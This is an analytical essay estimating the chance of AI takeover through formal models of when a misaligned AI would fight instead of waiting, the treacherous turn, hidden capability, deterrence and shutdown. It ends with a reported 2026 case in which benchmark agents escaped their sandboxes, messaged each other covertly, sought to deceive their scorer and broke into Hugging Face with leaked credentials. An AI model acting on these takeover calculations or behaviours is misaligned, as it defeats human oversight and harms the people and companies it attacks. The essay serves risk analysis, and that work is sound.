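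Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. But people and AI systems could make billions of small trades, for example computing time for a medical discovery, and the expected gains from future trade would make peace more valuable than victory. This would raise V(wait) in the threshold. A legal right not to be switched off is meant to do the same, but they doubt that people could credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI improved.

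Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that trade protects people only while they supply something AI needs. He points out that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from humans. Their proposal seems promising while AI still depends on human workers, chip factories and power stations, but much less so afterwards.

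### The confrontation game

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reaches a starker result. In its model, an AI system earns a fixed reward at each step and faces a fixed chance that people shut it down for good. It can instead take over immediately, take a one-off penalty and collect the reward forever. A discount factor sets how much less the system values later rewards. With a factor of 0.99, each step counts 1% less than the one before.

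With a reward of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. Taking over is worth 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99, minus any reward lost in doing so, so the system does better by taking over if it loses less than about 49 steps' reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, it would give up at most 3.7 steps' reward to take over. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would not take over even if it lost no reward by doing so and faced a 50% chance of shutdown at every step.

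Saklakov then lets people respond. They either trust the system or strike first, while the system either cooperates or fights. He describes the payoffs in words:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | High for both | Very low for humans, full value of takeover for the AI |
| Humans strike first | Moderate for humans, zero for the AI | Low for both |

Saklakov finds no stable peace if the AI would lose nothing by taking over. The AI would exploit people's trust, so people strike first, and the AI, expecting this, fights. If the AI would lose something by taking over, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

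This result depends mostly on its assumptions. Saklakov assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds, that one AI system faces a united humanity, that each side knows the other's incentives, and that waiting never makes success easier or more likely. He notes that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting did help, but that case matters most because AI systems are improving quickly. If success is guaranteed, a system that wants control even if it has to fight for it has no reason to hold back, so the assumptions exclude most of what O is meant to measure.

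The model is more informative if we add a chance of failure to his numbers. If a failed attempt is worth nothing and we ignore the cost of fighting, then with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth about 50 and winning about 99. The system should therefore fight only if its chance of winning is above about 51%. With a 10% chance of shutdown per step, cooperating is worth about 9 and the threshold falls to about 9%. With a 0.1% chance, the threshold rises to about 92%.

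The bar for attempting a takeover is very sensitive to how likely people are to use the off-switch. A higher risk of shutdown lowers the bar, which is awkward because being able to shut AI systems down is a basic safety measure. But a working off-switch also lowers the system's chance of winning, so keeping one may still make an attempt less likely. The most dangerous combination is a frequent threat of shutdown and a switch the system thinks it can disable.

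### Striking out of fear

A fight could start even if neither side wants one. In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe. People might install new shutdown mechanisms purely as a precaution, and an AI system might copy itself to outside servers purely to survive a mistake. Each would have trouble telling the other's precautions from preparations for an attack.

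Take the nearly content system again, with a V(wait) of 95 if people leave it alone and a 40% chance of winning an open fight. Normally it would not fight. But if it thinks there is a chance f that people are about to shut it down, waiting is worth only 95 × (1 − f), which falls below 40 once f is above about 58%. People who suspected the system of thinking this way would have more reason to shut it down, which would raise f further.

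Saklakov's table allows for this outcome too. If the AI expects people to strike first, it gets nothing by cooperating, so even a low payoff from fighting may be better. Mutual attack and peace can then both be equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes a similar point about rival states, which might become quick to attack even if their fears of a first strike were unjustified.

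Fearon objects that the security dilemma does not by itself explain why the two sides fail to reach a deal, and that something like a commitment problem is also needed. Such a problem seems easy to find between an AI and its developer. A shutdown might take seconds, so whichever side moves first could gain a large advantage, and no outside body could hold the developer to a promise not to shut the AI down.

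A clash that began with a system resisting shutdown could also grow into an attempt to take control. Human wars sometimes stay limited because both sides recognise the same stopping points, such as a coastline or a ban on certain weapons. Goldstein doubts that humans and AI would share many of these. AI systems may have no territory or civilians that people could agree to spare, and their data centres may be in human cities.

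### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described an AI system that cooperates while it is weak, because people would stop it if it showed its real aims. Once it is strong enough to win, it turns on them without warning. He called this the treacherous turn. Such a system waits until p reaches the threshold. Until then it behaves just as a system with good aims would, so people can learn very little about its aims from its behaviour.

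Mohseni proves a related result about hiding capability. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such systems are not too common, then every highly capable system hides its ability as long as it loses less by hiding than it expects to gain from being allowed to continue. If continuing is worth 100 and testers have a 30% chance of detecting the concealment, the system hides whenever doing so would lose it less than 70. This applies to well-meaning systems too, so concealment would not prove hostile intent, but it would leave people unsure how close a system was to being able to win.

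If patient systems wait until they are strong, early attempts must come from systems with a reason to hurry. A system might hurry because it expects its developer to retrain or replace it, because it overrates its chances, or because it cares little about the distant future. Saklakov adds that one misaligned system might confront humans early to get ahead of another. Open attempts would then tend to come either too early, from weak systems, or late, from strong ones. There could be exceptions, such as a system with even odds of success that attacks because it doubts it will last until its odds improve.

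It may be hard for an AI system to stay patient for long. It has to keep its goal through retraining and hide it through every test. If it runs as many copies, all of them have to hold back, since one reckless copy could give the others away. The models that overstepped their limits in the 2026 tests did so to finish their current task, which does not look patient. But a patient system would have stayed within its limits, so those tests cannot show how rare patience is.

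A system strong enough to win an open fight might not need one if it could gain the same control in secret. The takeover would still be overt if the system completed it openly, for example by disabling the armed forces or issuing an ultimatum.

### Whether people could deter an AI system

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that an AI outside human control would have different motives from a human enemy and "might be impossible to deter or threaten". They wrote the paper at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, so they come from a field where people take deterrence seriously. But they only raise the possibility that deterrence would not work, and do not argue for it at length.

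Threats of punishment work by lowering V(fail), but a system that expects deletion anyway has little more to lose. This is why Salib and Goldstein think additional legal penalties would deter AI systems very little. A worse threat would, in principle, deter more. For the system facing replacement, lowering V(fail) from 0 to −50 raises the chance of success it would need from 5% to (5 + 50) / (100 + 50), or about 37%. But people would have to find something the system regards as far worse than deletion, such as handing its resources to a successor with opposite aims, and be willing to carry out the threat.

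Punishment is even less effective against a system with many copies. If people delete only the copies that took part in an attempt, the rest go on pursuing the same goal. Failure might then be worth 55 to a system with a V(wait) of 60, and the chance of success it needs to justify an attempt would fall from 60% to (60 − 55) / (100 − 55), or about 11%. To deter such a system, people would have to threaten every copy of the model. The system might doubt that a company would carry out that threat if thousands of customers depended on those copies.

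Mohseni expects people's threats against an AI to become weaker as it grows more capable. In his model, people's leverage is the share of output the AI would lose without human cooperation, plus the damage people could do to it as a share of what it could produce. If these are 10% and 15%, people's leverage is 25%. If the AI's productive capacity then grows tenfold while the damage people can do stays the same, the 15% becomes 1.5% and their leverage falls to 11.5%. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that the damage people can do will not keep pace with the AI's capacity.

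Even if people lose their leverage, a fight may not follow. They might accept bad terms, and Mohseni's model allows for a peaceful agreement that leaves them worse off than before AI existed. He also accepts that an AI that no longer needs people could leave them alone, unless its goals are insatiable, as in Bales's argument.

People may still be able to deter an AI system. Secure data centres and tested shutdown procedures lower p, which should matter to any system that weighs its odds, whether or not it fears punishment. People could also raise V(wait), for example by promising to store a replaced model and run it again later. If this raised V(wait) from 5 to 60, the bar would rise from 5% to 60%, a bigger effect than the extreme punishment had. However, the system would have to believe the promise, and it would have little reason to if it had seen people break earlier ones.

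### Low, middling and high values for O

O covers the whole period of an estimate, so small yearly chances add up. If the chance of an open attempt is 5% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one attempt over ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. O includes only attempts by AI capable enough to satisfy C.

A low value, 0.2 or less, makes sense for someone who thinks capable systems could usually take control secretly, without an open fight at the end. This is hardly reassuring, because it moves the risk from overt to covert takeover. A better reason for a low value would be evidence that systems with misaligned goals do well enough under human control to prefer it to a risky takeover attempt. Developers might get such evidence by offering models a choice between a safe, modest reward and a risky bid for more, provided the models believed the offer was real.

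At present, a value between about 0.3 and 0.6 seems most reasonable for someone who expects both patient and impatient systems and doesn't know how often a hidden plan would end in open force. The main reason for this range is that there is so little evidence. In the formal models, certain conditions favour fighting, but nobody has measured how far those conditions hold for real systems.

An O of 0.8 or more requires a stronger view about those conditions. Developers might keep replacing capable models that have other goals, while monitoring blocks the hidden routes, so that the only option left is open force. Or people might try to shut down AI on a large scale after it has become able to resist. A high O based on such desperate attempts would be paired with a lower W. One could also reach a high O by arguing that nearly every secret takeover must end in an openly hostile act, but this would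 be paired with a high W.

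## Whether they could win

The two remaining factors are C, the chance that AI capable enough to take over comes to exist, and W, the chance that an open attempt wins for good. Both depend on how strong AI systems are compared with people, so the same doubt can easily be counted twice. If "capable enough" means certain to win, W is 1 by definition and all the doubt belongs in C, but if it means only able to cause serious trouble, C may already be 1 and the doubt belongs in W. A workable rule is to count a system as capable enough once it would have at least a one-in-ten chance of winning against the people and defences of its day. W is then the chance that an open attempt by such a system wins for good.

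### What each side holds

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, sees few cases in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He compared a person supervising a far more intelligent AI to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). But the adult is also bigger than the child and owns the house, whereas people would start with most of the advantages over AI other than intelligence.

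| What people hold | Why it matters | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations, data centres and chip factories | AI stops without electricity and runs down without new hardware | Robots that can do the maintenance, or people who go on doing it for the AI |
| Armed forces | Soldiers can seize or destroy the buildings where AI runs | Weapons and communications that depend on AI |
| Numbers and dispersal | Eight billion people live almost everywhere | Dependence on a few central institutions and networks |
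| AI systems on their side | These can look for attacks and build defences at the attacker's speed | Flaws that all the systems share, or cooperation between them |

In his second lecture, Christiano said future AI systems would have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons, according to Wiblin's outline in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He also said that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster, as BetaKit reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

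Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks AI could win without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Cold Takes, he assumes that around 2036 somebody builds a system able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers, and research ways to run more copies on each computer.

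An AI copy that runs all year works 8,760 hours, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee, so 300 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees. However, the number of copies depends on how much computing each one needs. If each needs 100 times as much as Karnofsky assumed, there would be 3 million copies instead of 300 million. Counting copies also overstates the AIs' advantage, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and extra researchers can't speed up physical processes such as concrete setting. The argument still succeeds against anyone who puts C near zero only because they doubt that superintelligence is possible.

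Karnofsky assumes from the outset that the AI systems coordinate against people. He responds to the idea that many companies' systems would balance each other by saying that the important comparison is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans. That follows if the systems all cooperate, but their cooperation is a big assumption. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a reason to take that assumption seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three top models, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

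Ten minds could reach an agreement more easily than ten million, but whether they would want to depends on how alike they are. If each of ten models independently had a 50% chance of joining a revolt, the chance that all ten joined would be about one in a thousand. If similar training had given them all the same flaw, so that either all of them joined or none did, the chance would be 50%. A revolt might not need all ten, but any that stayed loyal could warn people and help them fight. The rebels would also face the commitment problem that Fearon described between states, because nothing would stop the strongest from breaking a promise to share power afterwards. Copies of one model with the same goal would mostly avoid this problem.

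There is some small-scale evidence about hacking and persuasion. Field recounts a UK AI Security Institute test that Christiano described in his first lecture. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on a public software site, and the project's maintainer was in its way. Without anyone telling it how to get past the maintainer, the agent created a second persona, which posed as a user of the product and vouched for the request, and it also broke into the maintainer's email. But the maintainer was a single volunteer, whereas members of an army or a ministry can check a strange request with each other, and many have procedures for doing so.

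### "Just shut it down"

The simplest defence against an AI takeover is to turn the system off, and how well that works depends mostly on where the system runs and who has to agree. An engineer can stop a single agent in seconds, and a company can quickly disconnect its own data centres if its managers decide to. Stopping every copy of a widely sold model takes cooperation from cloud providers, customers and foreign governments. If a copy has leaked, the developer may have no way to shut it down.

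Karnofsky accepts that if everyone could see that AI systems were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are, which would drastically cut the number of AI copies. He therefore expects a capable system to first secure a site that is safe from shutdown. It might find human partners to own the property, or make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. He thinks people would see that the AI systems there were seeking autonomy, gathering resources and doing some unethical things, but could easily remain unsure how large the threat was. Meanwhile, the systems might gain enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack the site, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

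Suppose an AI had 300 million copies running and a shutdown removed 99% of them. The remaining 3 million would still outnumber the personnel of the US armed forces. But they would need the remaining 1% of the hardware, with electricity, cooling and network connections, while the authorities were looking for it. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. Shutdown is therefore most promising against a system that needs enormous amounts of computing, and less so once somebody, perhaps the system itself, has found ways to run it on less.

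A shutdown of many sites also has to work at nearly all of them. If AI runs at 100 sites and an order to stop has a 99% chance of working at each, the chance that it works everywhere is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, provided the failures are independent. One site that stays on, though not itself a takeover, matters if it has enough resources to rebuild, and if people relax because they think they have won.

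Christiano emphasises the politics. In remarks reported by Gibbs, he said an AI system working against a government could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals against each other. If the government took drastic action, the system could confuse the public about whether the problem was AI, a government abusing AI or technology companies abusing it. People might then resist the shutdown, some out of a reasonable fear of a coup. BetaKit also reports his concerns that AI could disrupt people's efforts to coordinate and that anyone who gave up AI while rivals kept it would be taking a risk.

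Dependence on AI makes the decision to shut it down harder, even if nobody interferes with that decision. The AI researcher Connor Leahy argued in an interview with Clearer Thinking that there would be no shut-off button, because companies' valuations depended on deploying AI widely and hobbyists were running open models on their own machines. His host pointed out that a button at 90% of companies might not help if the other 10% had none.

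The more an outage would cost a company, the more likely a takeover attempt must be before switching off its AI is in the company's interest. Suppose a week's outage would cost $1 billion, and a real takeover attempt would cost the company the whole $100 billion it is worth. If the switch works and the company considers only its own losses, it should switch the AI off once it puts the chance of a real attempt above 1%. If its customers later depend on the AI so much that a week's outage costs $20 billion, the threshold rises to 20%. A capable system attempting a takeover would try to keep the evidence too weak to reach that threshold. Because the company leaves out what everyone else would lose in a takeover, its threshold is too high from the public's point of view. Falling back on an older model or manual procedures would lower the cost of an outage, but only if the company had kept them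 in working order.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat control as a property of the whole system of people, institutions and machines, so a working switch is only part of it. In their October 2026 analysis they list distributed systems, human dependence and the difficulty of detecting a problem as reasons why a simple off-switch may not be enough. They write the relationship as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

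Here C_AI(t) is what AI can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) is what people and institutions can do to understand, monitor and interrupt it. Neither has an agreed unit, so the formula can't give a measured value, but it does help separate the claim that AI is gaining on control from the claim that AI has overtaken it. On an invented scale, AI's capability might rise from 10 to 20 while control rises from 30 to 35. The gap rises from −20 to −15, but people are still well ahead. So evidence that AI is improving faster than oversight, which people often cite as proof of danger, doesn't show that people can no longer stop it, and a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe.

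Shutdown seems a good response to an early, hurried takeover attempt by a system in a known place, but a much worse one if the system has waited until hospitals, banks and armies rely on it. The same company could face either situation, depending on how long its systems wait before acting.

### Killing everyone and taking control

The most careful doubts about whether AI could defeat humanity concern extinction. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, a co-author, described the study for general readers in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, under a subtitle stating that a little maths shows it wouldn't be that easy.

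The RAND team examined three ways AI might contribute to extinction: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate to do harm). They found extinction possible but extremely difficult to bring about, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. Pandemics looked like a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. In RAND's analysis, an AI would need to aim for extinction, control key physical systems, get people to help without their discovering what they were helping with, and keep running when nobody was left to maintain it. The Sociable notes that the researchers still thought AI could do considerable damage if it had such an aim, access to critical systems and the authority to make decisions.

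A disaster that killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people would still leave 800,000 survivors. Because people live all over the planet, some would be on remote islands or in other isolated communities, and their descendants might repopulate the Earth.

Taking control is easier than causing extinction in almost every respect. An AI could take control without killing everyone in a remote fishing village, because the villagers couldn't stop it. It could also keep using human workers. Engineers might keep the power stations going because the AI paid them, threatened them or supplied their town with food. The AI would need to control only the institutions and machines that could otherwise remove it. Someone can therefore accept everything in the RAND study, think extinction very unlikely, and still have a high W.

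The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns on such risks, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the order of events matters. The group says an AI that had already taken control would be in no hurry, since it might have billions of years to carry out its plans. Many of the obstacles RAND found would be smaller by then, because no organised opponent would be left. This is a fair criticism of any estimate that treats extinction as the first move, but it concerns what an AI could do after winning, not whether it would want to kill people.

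An AI's need for human workers also gives people some leverage after a defeat. They could strike, sabotage equipment or work slowly, as people under occupation have often done. Many empires ruled large populations with small garrisons and local helpers, then lost control when the helpers changed sides. W requires a lasting victory, so a system that still needed millions of resentful technicians might not have achieved it. The system would be much safer once robots could do their jobs.

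Sienicki and Sienicki describe the path to an existential catastrophe as a chain of six transitions: a hazardous process has real effects, these spread widely, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, recovery fails, and the outcome becomes permanent. They give no probabilities, but if each transition were 70% likely given the one before, the final outcome would be only about 12% likely. However, they note that a path may enter at a later stage and that some transitions may happen together. A takeover might also skip the catastrophe if governments surrendered to avoid one.

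### Intelligence without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader case for doubt in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago, but are far more powerful because their technology and institutions have changed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect better AI to make people more powerful in the same way. A system that reasons brilliantly would still have only the power that someone gave it or that it seized.

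Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI will spread slowly. A better method has to become a useful product, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes would do the most harm, because hospitals, armies and grid operators have to be careful. There, a system would have to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone trusted it with more. People could limit its access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, none of which requires its goals to be good.

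If this is right, AI might become extremely capable at intellectual tasks long before it had much control over anything physical. Under the one-in-ten rule, C would stay low for a long time.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, has raised related doubts about takeover, concerning the limits to intelligence and existing power structures. Some problems hardly get easier with more thought. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't forecast the weather for a particular afternoon next year, or be certain that a particular officer would obey an order. A plan that depends on many such predictions can fail however clever the planner is. Existing power structures are also a serious obstacle. States and large companies already have money, weapons and legal authority, would use their own AI to protect their position, and have long experience of dealing with ambitious rivals.

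Some critics of the argument about slow adoption point out that not all organisations are careful. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X after a badly tested update. The company briefly took it offline, and millions of people went on asking it questions after it returned. A takeover would need only enough careless users, and competition might make careful ones less patient. But the Grok case is poor evidence about how armies will behave, because an army that deploys a bad system risks its own soldiers, whereas a social network risks embarrassment.

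A better reply is that an AI might become dangerous before it had spread at all. AI companies use their own systems for research first, and they don't need permission from institutions such as hospitals to do so. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises an interview in which Christiano argued that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that gave people very little chance of controlling it. Gibbs says he can imagine AI going from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" in a few months. Institutions that need decades to adopt a technology might also need more than a few months to prepare a defence against it.

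An AI wouldn't need perfect foresight to win, because its opponents would face the same uncertainty and be less able to deal with it. It could also choose simple plans with few steps. But uncertainty still tends to favour people, because they can survive many failed attempts against them, while an AI whose first open attempt fails may not get another.

Power structures could help either side. An AI that persuaded, paid or threatened a few of an institution's leaders might be able to use the whole institution. But officials who suspect their superiors of acting for an AI may stop obeying them.

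Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for the next few years and for systems that would have to seize control from outside. It weakens as people give AI more to run. The protections they describe also depend on people continuing to choose them. They expect ordinary caution, commercial interest and regulation to produce those choices, which supports the claim that a takeover is unlikely. If that expectation is too optimistic, the protections support only the claim that a takeover would be easy to avert.

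### What AI systems could do by November 2026

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, as it defines the term, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. In July, according to Wiblin, the agents in OpenAI's test took over the computer cluster running their own evaluation. Christiano described the harm from this and similar events as "very small-scale", in remarks that BetaKit reported in October. But he also saw a real chance that within 6 to 18 months it would be very hard for humanity to win against AI systems that fought it.

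He supports this partly with a Center for AI Safety benchmark of jobs that take freelancers about 10 hours. Infobae reports that AI systems completed under 2% of these acceptably a year ago and now complete around 40%. That is very fast progress, but a takeover would still be very unlikely to succeed if it required many steps of this difficulty and the system got only one try at each. With ten such steps, the chance of completing them all would be 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000.

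If copies of a system can make five independent tries at a step, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises to about 44%. This assumes that the system can tell which try worked, that it doesn't make the same mistake each time, and that failed tries don't set it back. The last assumption matters most in a conflict, because a failed break-in can set off an alarm. Good detection therefore helps more against unreliable systems than their success rates alone would suggest.

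Christiano also believes that AI made more progress in mathematics during October 2026 than mathematicians had made in the previous decade. He worries that the same could happen in machine learning, the field that produces AI, because the two fields have a lot in common. According to BetaKit, he accepts that machine learning is "messier" and held back more by shortages of computing power. Infobae reports that over two months he raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress will keep accelerating, from 50% to about two-thirds, but warned that the data behind the estimate are weak.

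He said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had reached a similar conclusion after weeks with Anthropic's private data, but could not publish the results. Outsiders still have to take a good deal on trust, although on 5 November METR did publish an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* lists that assessment among its references.

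Forecasts of when AI might pass the best humans vary a lot, even among people who have worried about takeover for years. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year assumes that developers do not slow down. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) in June that he expected it in roughly two to three years. Greenblatt thinks AI might fully automate AI research by 2030 or 2031 and lead to superintelligence by 2032 or 2033, according to a summary of the August Dwarkesh Podcast episode. In his scenario, four or five years of progress could then happen in one. Zvi wrote in *AI #195*, published on 19 November, that AI able to overthrow governments might or might not arrive within a year.

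None of the 2026 evidence comes from a system that kept itself running for months while people tried to stop it, or one that maintained a power station or commanded troops. A computer can practise mathematics, programming and hacking quickly, with a clear sign of success. Governing a hostile population could be much harder to learn that way. If so, AI would score 100% on today's benchmarks some time before it could win a war.

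### Low, middling and high values for C and W

C depends heavily on the period. For the single year from November 2026, 0.2 or less seems reasonable for someone who finds Christiano's forecast too fast, while accepting the forecast in full means a value of at least a third. It could be higher, since a large number of weaker systems might also meet the one-in-ten test. For a period that runs to 2040, a low value would require a specific obstacle. For example, progress on physical work might stall, or institutions might refuse to give AI systems access to anything important, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

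A C of 0.3 to 0.6 is reasonable for a period of about three years, or for a longer one if someone expects AI to master research well before the physical world. For the period to 2040, 0.8 or more is reasonable for someone who expects current trends to continue and doesn't expect governments to halt them. AI is improving so quickly in 2026 that a very low figure for that long a period is hard to defend. But benchmark results alone can't justify certainty, because they measure few of the things a takeover would require.

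W depends on which systems try. A value of 0.2 or less makes sense if most open attempts come from hurried systems that have just become capable enough. Their servers would be in known places, most other AI would still work for people, and officials would be willing to accept a costly outage. A value of 0.8 or more makes sense if most attempts come from patient systems that are far more capable than people and already run much of the economy and the armed forces. These systems would also need robots or reliable human helpers to maintain the supply of power and hardware, or their victory might not last.

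Someone who expects both kinds of attempt would give W, the overall chance of winning, a middling value. If 60% of attempts involve a hurried system with a 10% chance of winning, and 40% involve a patient one with an 80% chance, W is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. The evidence seems to best support a value between 0.3 and 0.6, but this range reflects ignorance about how common each kind of attempt would be more than any measurement of AI's strength.

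Several attempts are also more dangerous than one. If five hurried systems each make one attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This assumes that people learn nothing from the failures.

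## Whether earlier failures would give time to recover

People would probably learn a lot from five failed takeover attempts, and they might learn enough from much smaller failures. In writing on AI risk, a "warning shot" is a recoverable failure that shows people a larger danger before it arrives. The strongest argument for optimism about takeover is that there would be many warning shots, because small disasters are far more common than large ones, and that people who had lived through several would act before an irrecoverable one happened.

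### Korman's case

Zack Korman, a security engineer, argues from his experience of protecting computer systems that earlier failures would give people time to recover. He worried about AI doom himself in 2016, and he now runs Embroidery, a startup that uses AI to monitor AI agents. In October 2026 he debated Liron Shapira, who hosts the show Doom Debates and thinks AI could take over the world. As Shapira summarises Korman's view, security failures will give humanity plenty of chances to learn, fight back and, if necessary, stop the development of risky superintelligence.

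Shapira objected that he couldn't see anybody at the AI companies with a big red button to press. Korman replied that somebody at another company could tell OpenAI that its system was out of control, and that if OpenAI couldn't stop it, Donald Trump could send drones to destroy it. Korman accepts that AI may do serious harm, but he wants someone to explain why people who had felt that harm would be unable to reverse course.

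He also said that history is full of stories of disasters that could have happened but didn't. This is weaker evidence, because people can only look back on disasters that somebody survived. But his main argument fits the way security teams work. They assume that somebody will eventually break in, so they divide networks into sections, record what happens on them and keep backups. Most break-ins then cost the company money and embarrass it, and it fixes the flaw that let the attacker in.

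How much we can count on recoverable failures coming first depends on what share of failures would be irrecoverable. If the share is 1% and failures are independent, the chance that the first ten are all recoverable is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the share is 10%, the chance is about 35%.

Warnings also help only if people learn from them. Suppose the first failure has a 10% chance of being irrecoverable. If people learn nothing and that chance stays the same, the overall chance that at least one of twenty failures is irrecoverable is about 88%. If each failure teaches them enough to halve the chance for the next one, the overall chance is about 19%. But AI also becomes more capable between failures, and if that doubled the chance each time, it would offset the learning and bring the overall chance back to about 88%.

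### Only one first try

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that safety methods have to work on the first AI strong enough to take over, because people won't get another try if the methods fail. Developers can test the methods beforehand only on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they can't reach the probe to repair it after launch, and even careful teams have lost probes.

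Engineers sometimes succeed on the first try. Apollo 11, the first attempt to land people on the Moon, succeeded after Apollo 10 had rehearsed nearly everything except the landing. AI developers could similarly rehearse by giving each new system slightly more freedom than the last. But unlike the Moon, an AI system planning a treacherous turn would behave differently during the rehearsal.

Korman's argument depends on AI improving slowly enough for people to notice a failure, understand it and change what they do before any system can take over. In Greenblatt's scenario, four or five years of AI progress happen in one. If responding to a failure took three months, those three months would bring 12 to 15 months' worth of ordinary progress, and the fix would be for systems that were already out of date.

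Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't strictly need fast progress, since some system will be the first that could take over however slowly AI improves, but it is much stronger if progress is fast. With slow progress, the last system that couldn't take over would be very similar to the first that could, and a method that worked on one would probably work on the other. Slow progress would help much less with a system that has been waiting for its chance, because a small increase in its capability might change its behaviour completely.

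### The attack on Hugging Face

The best real test of these arguments is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into software through a given weakness. OpenAI ran the benchmark without the safeguards it uses in its products, in sandboxed computing environments closed off from the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be very persistent.

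Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other came from that group.

Two METR researchers and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what the agents had done and why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some agents noticed on 8 July that other agents were fetching software from the same store. They found that they could leave messages there by writing them in the names of new folders. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

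Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the "flag", the data that proves a successful break-in, for any of their tasks. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to the others. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. As far as METR knows, there was no transcript check, and the agents could have cheated without attacking anybody.

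On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. The next day agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's computers reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. In less than 13 hours they went from running code in one place to administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's computer clusters.

By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of the programs ("workers") that process datasets on Hugging Face's live system. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They changed one private code repository and proposed an edit to it, which never reached the live product.

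The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many ended at about the same time. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it did not end the runs in response.

### When people noticed

OpenAI had been getting warnings for two months. On 8 May an agent with a task it couldn't complete tried to break through the software store to reach the internet. On 26 May other agents succeeded, and around that time an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the network. The staff on call traced the alarm to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop.

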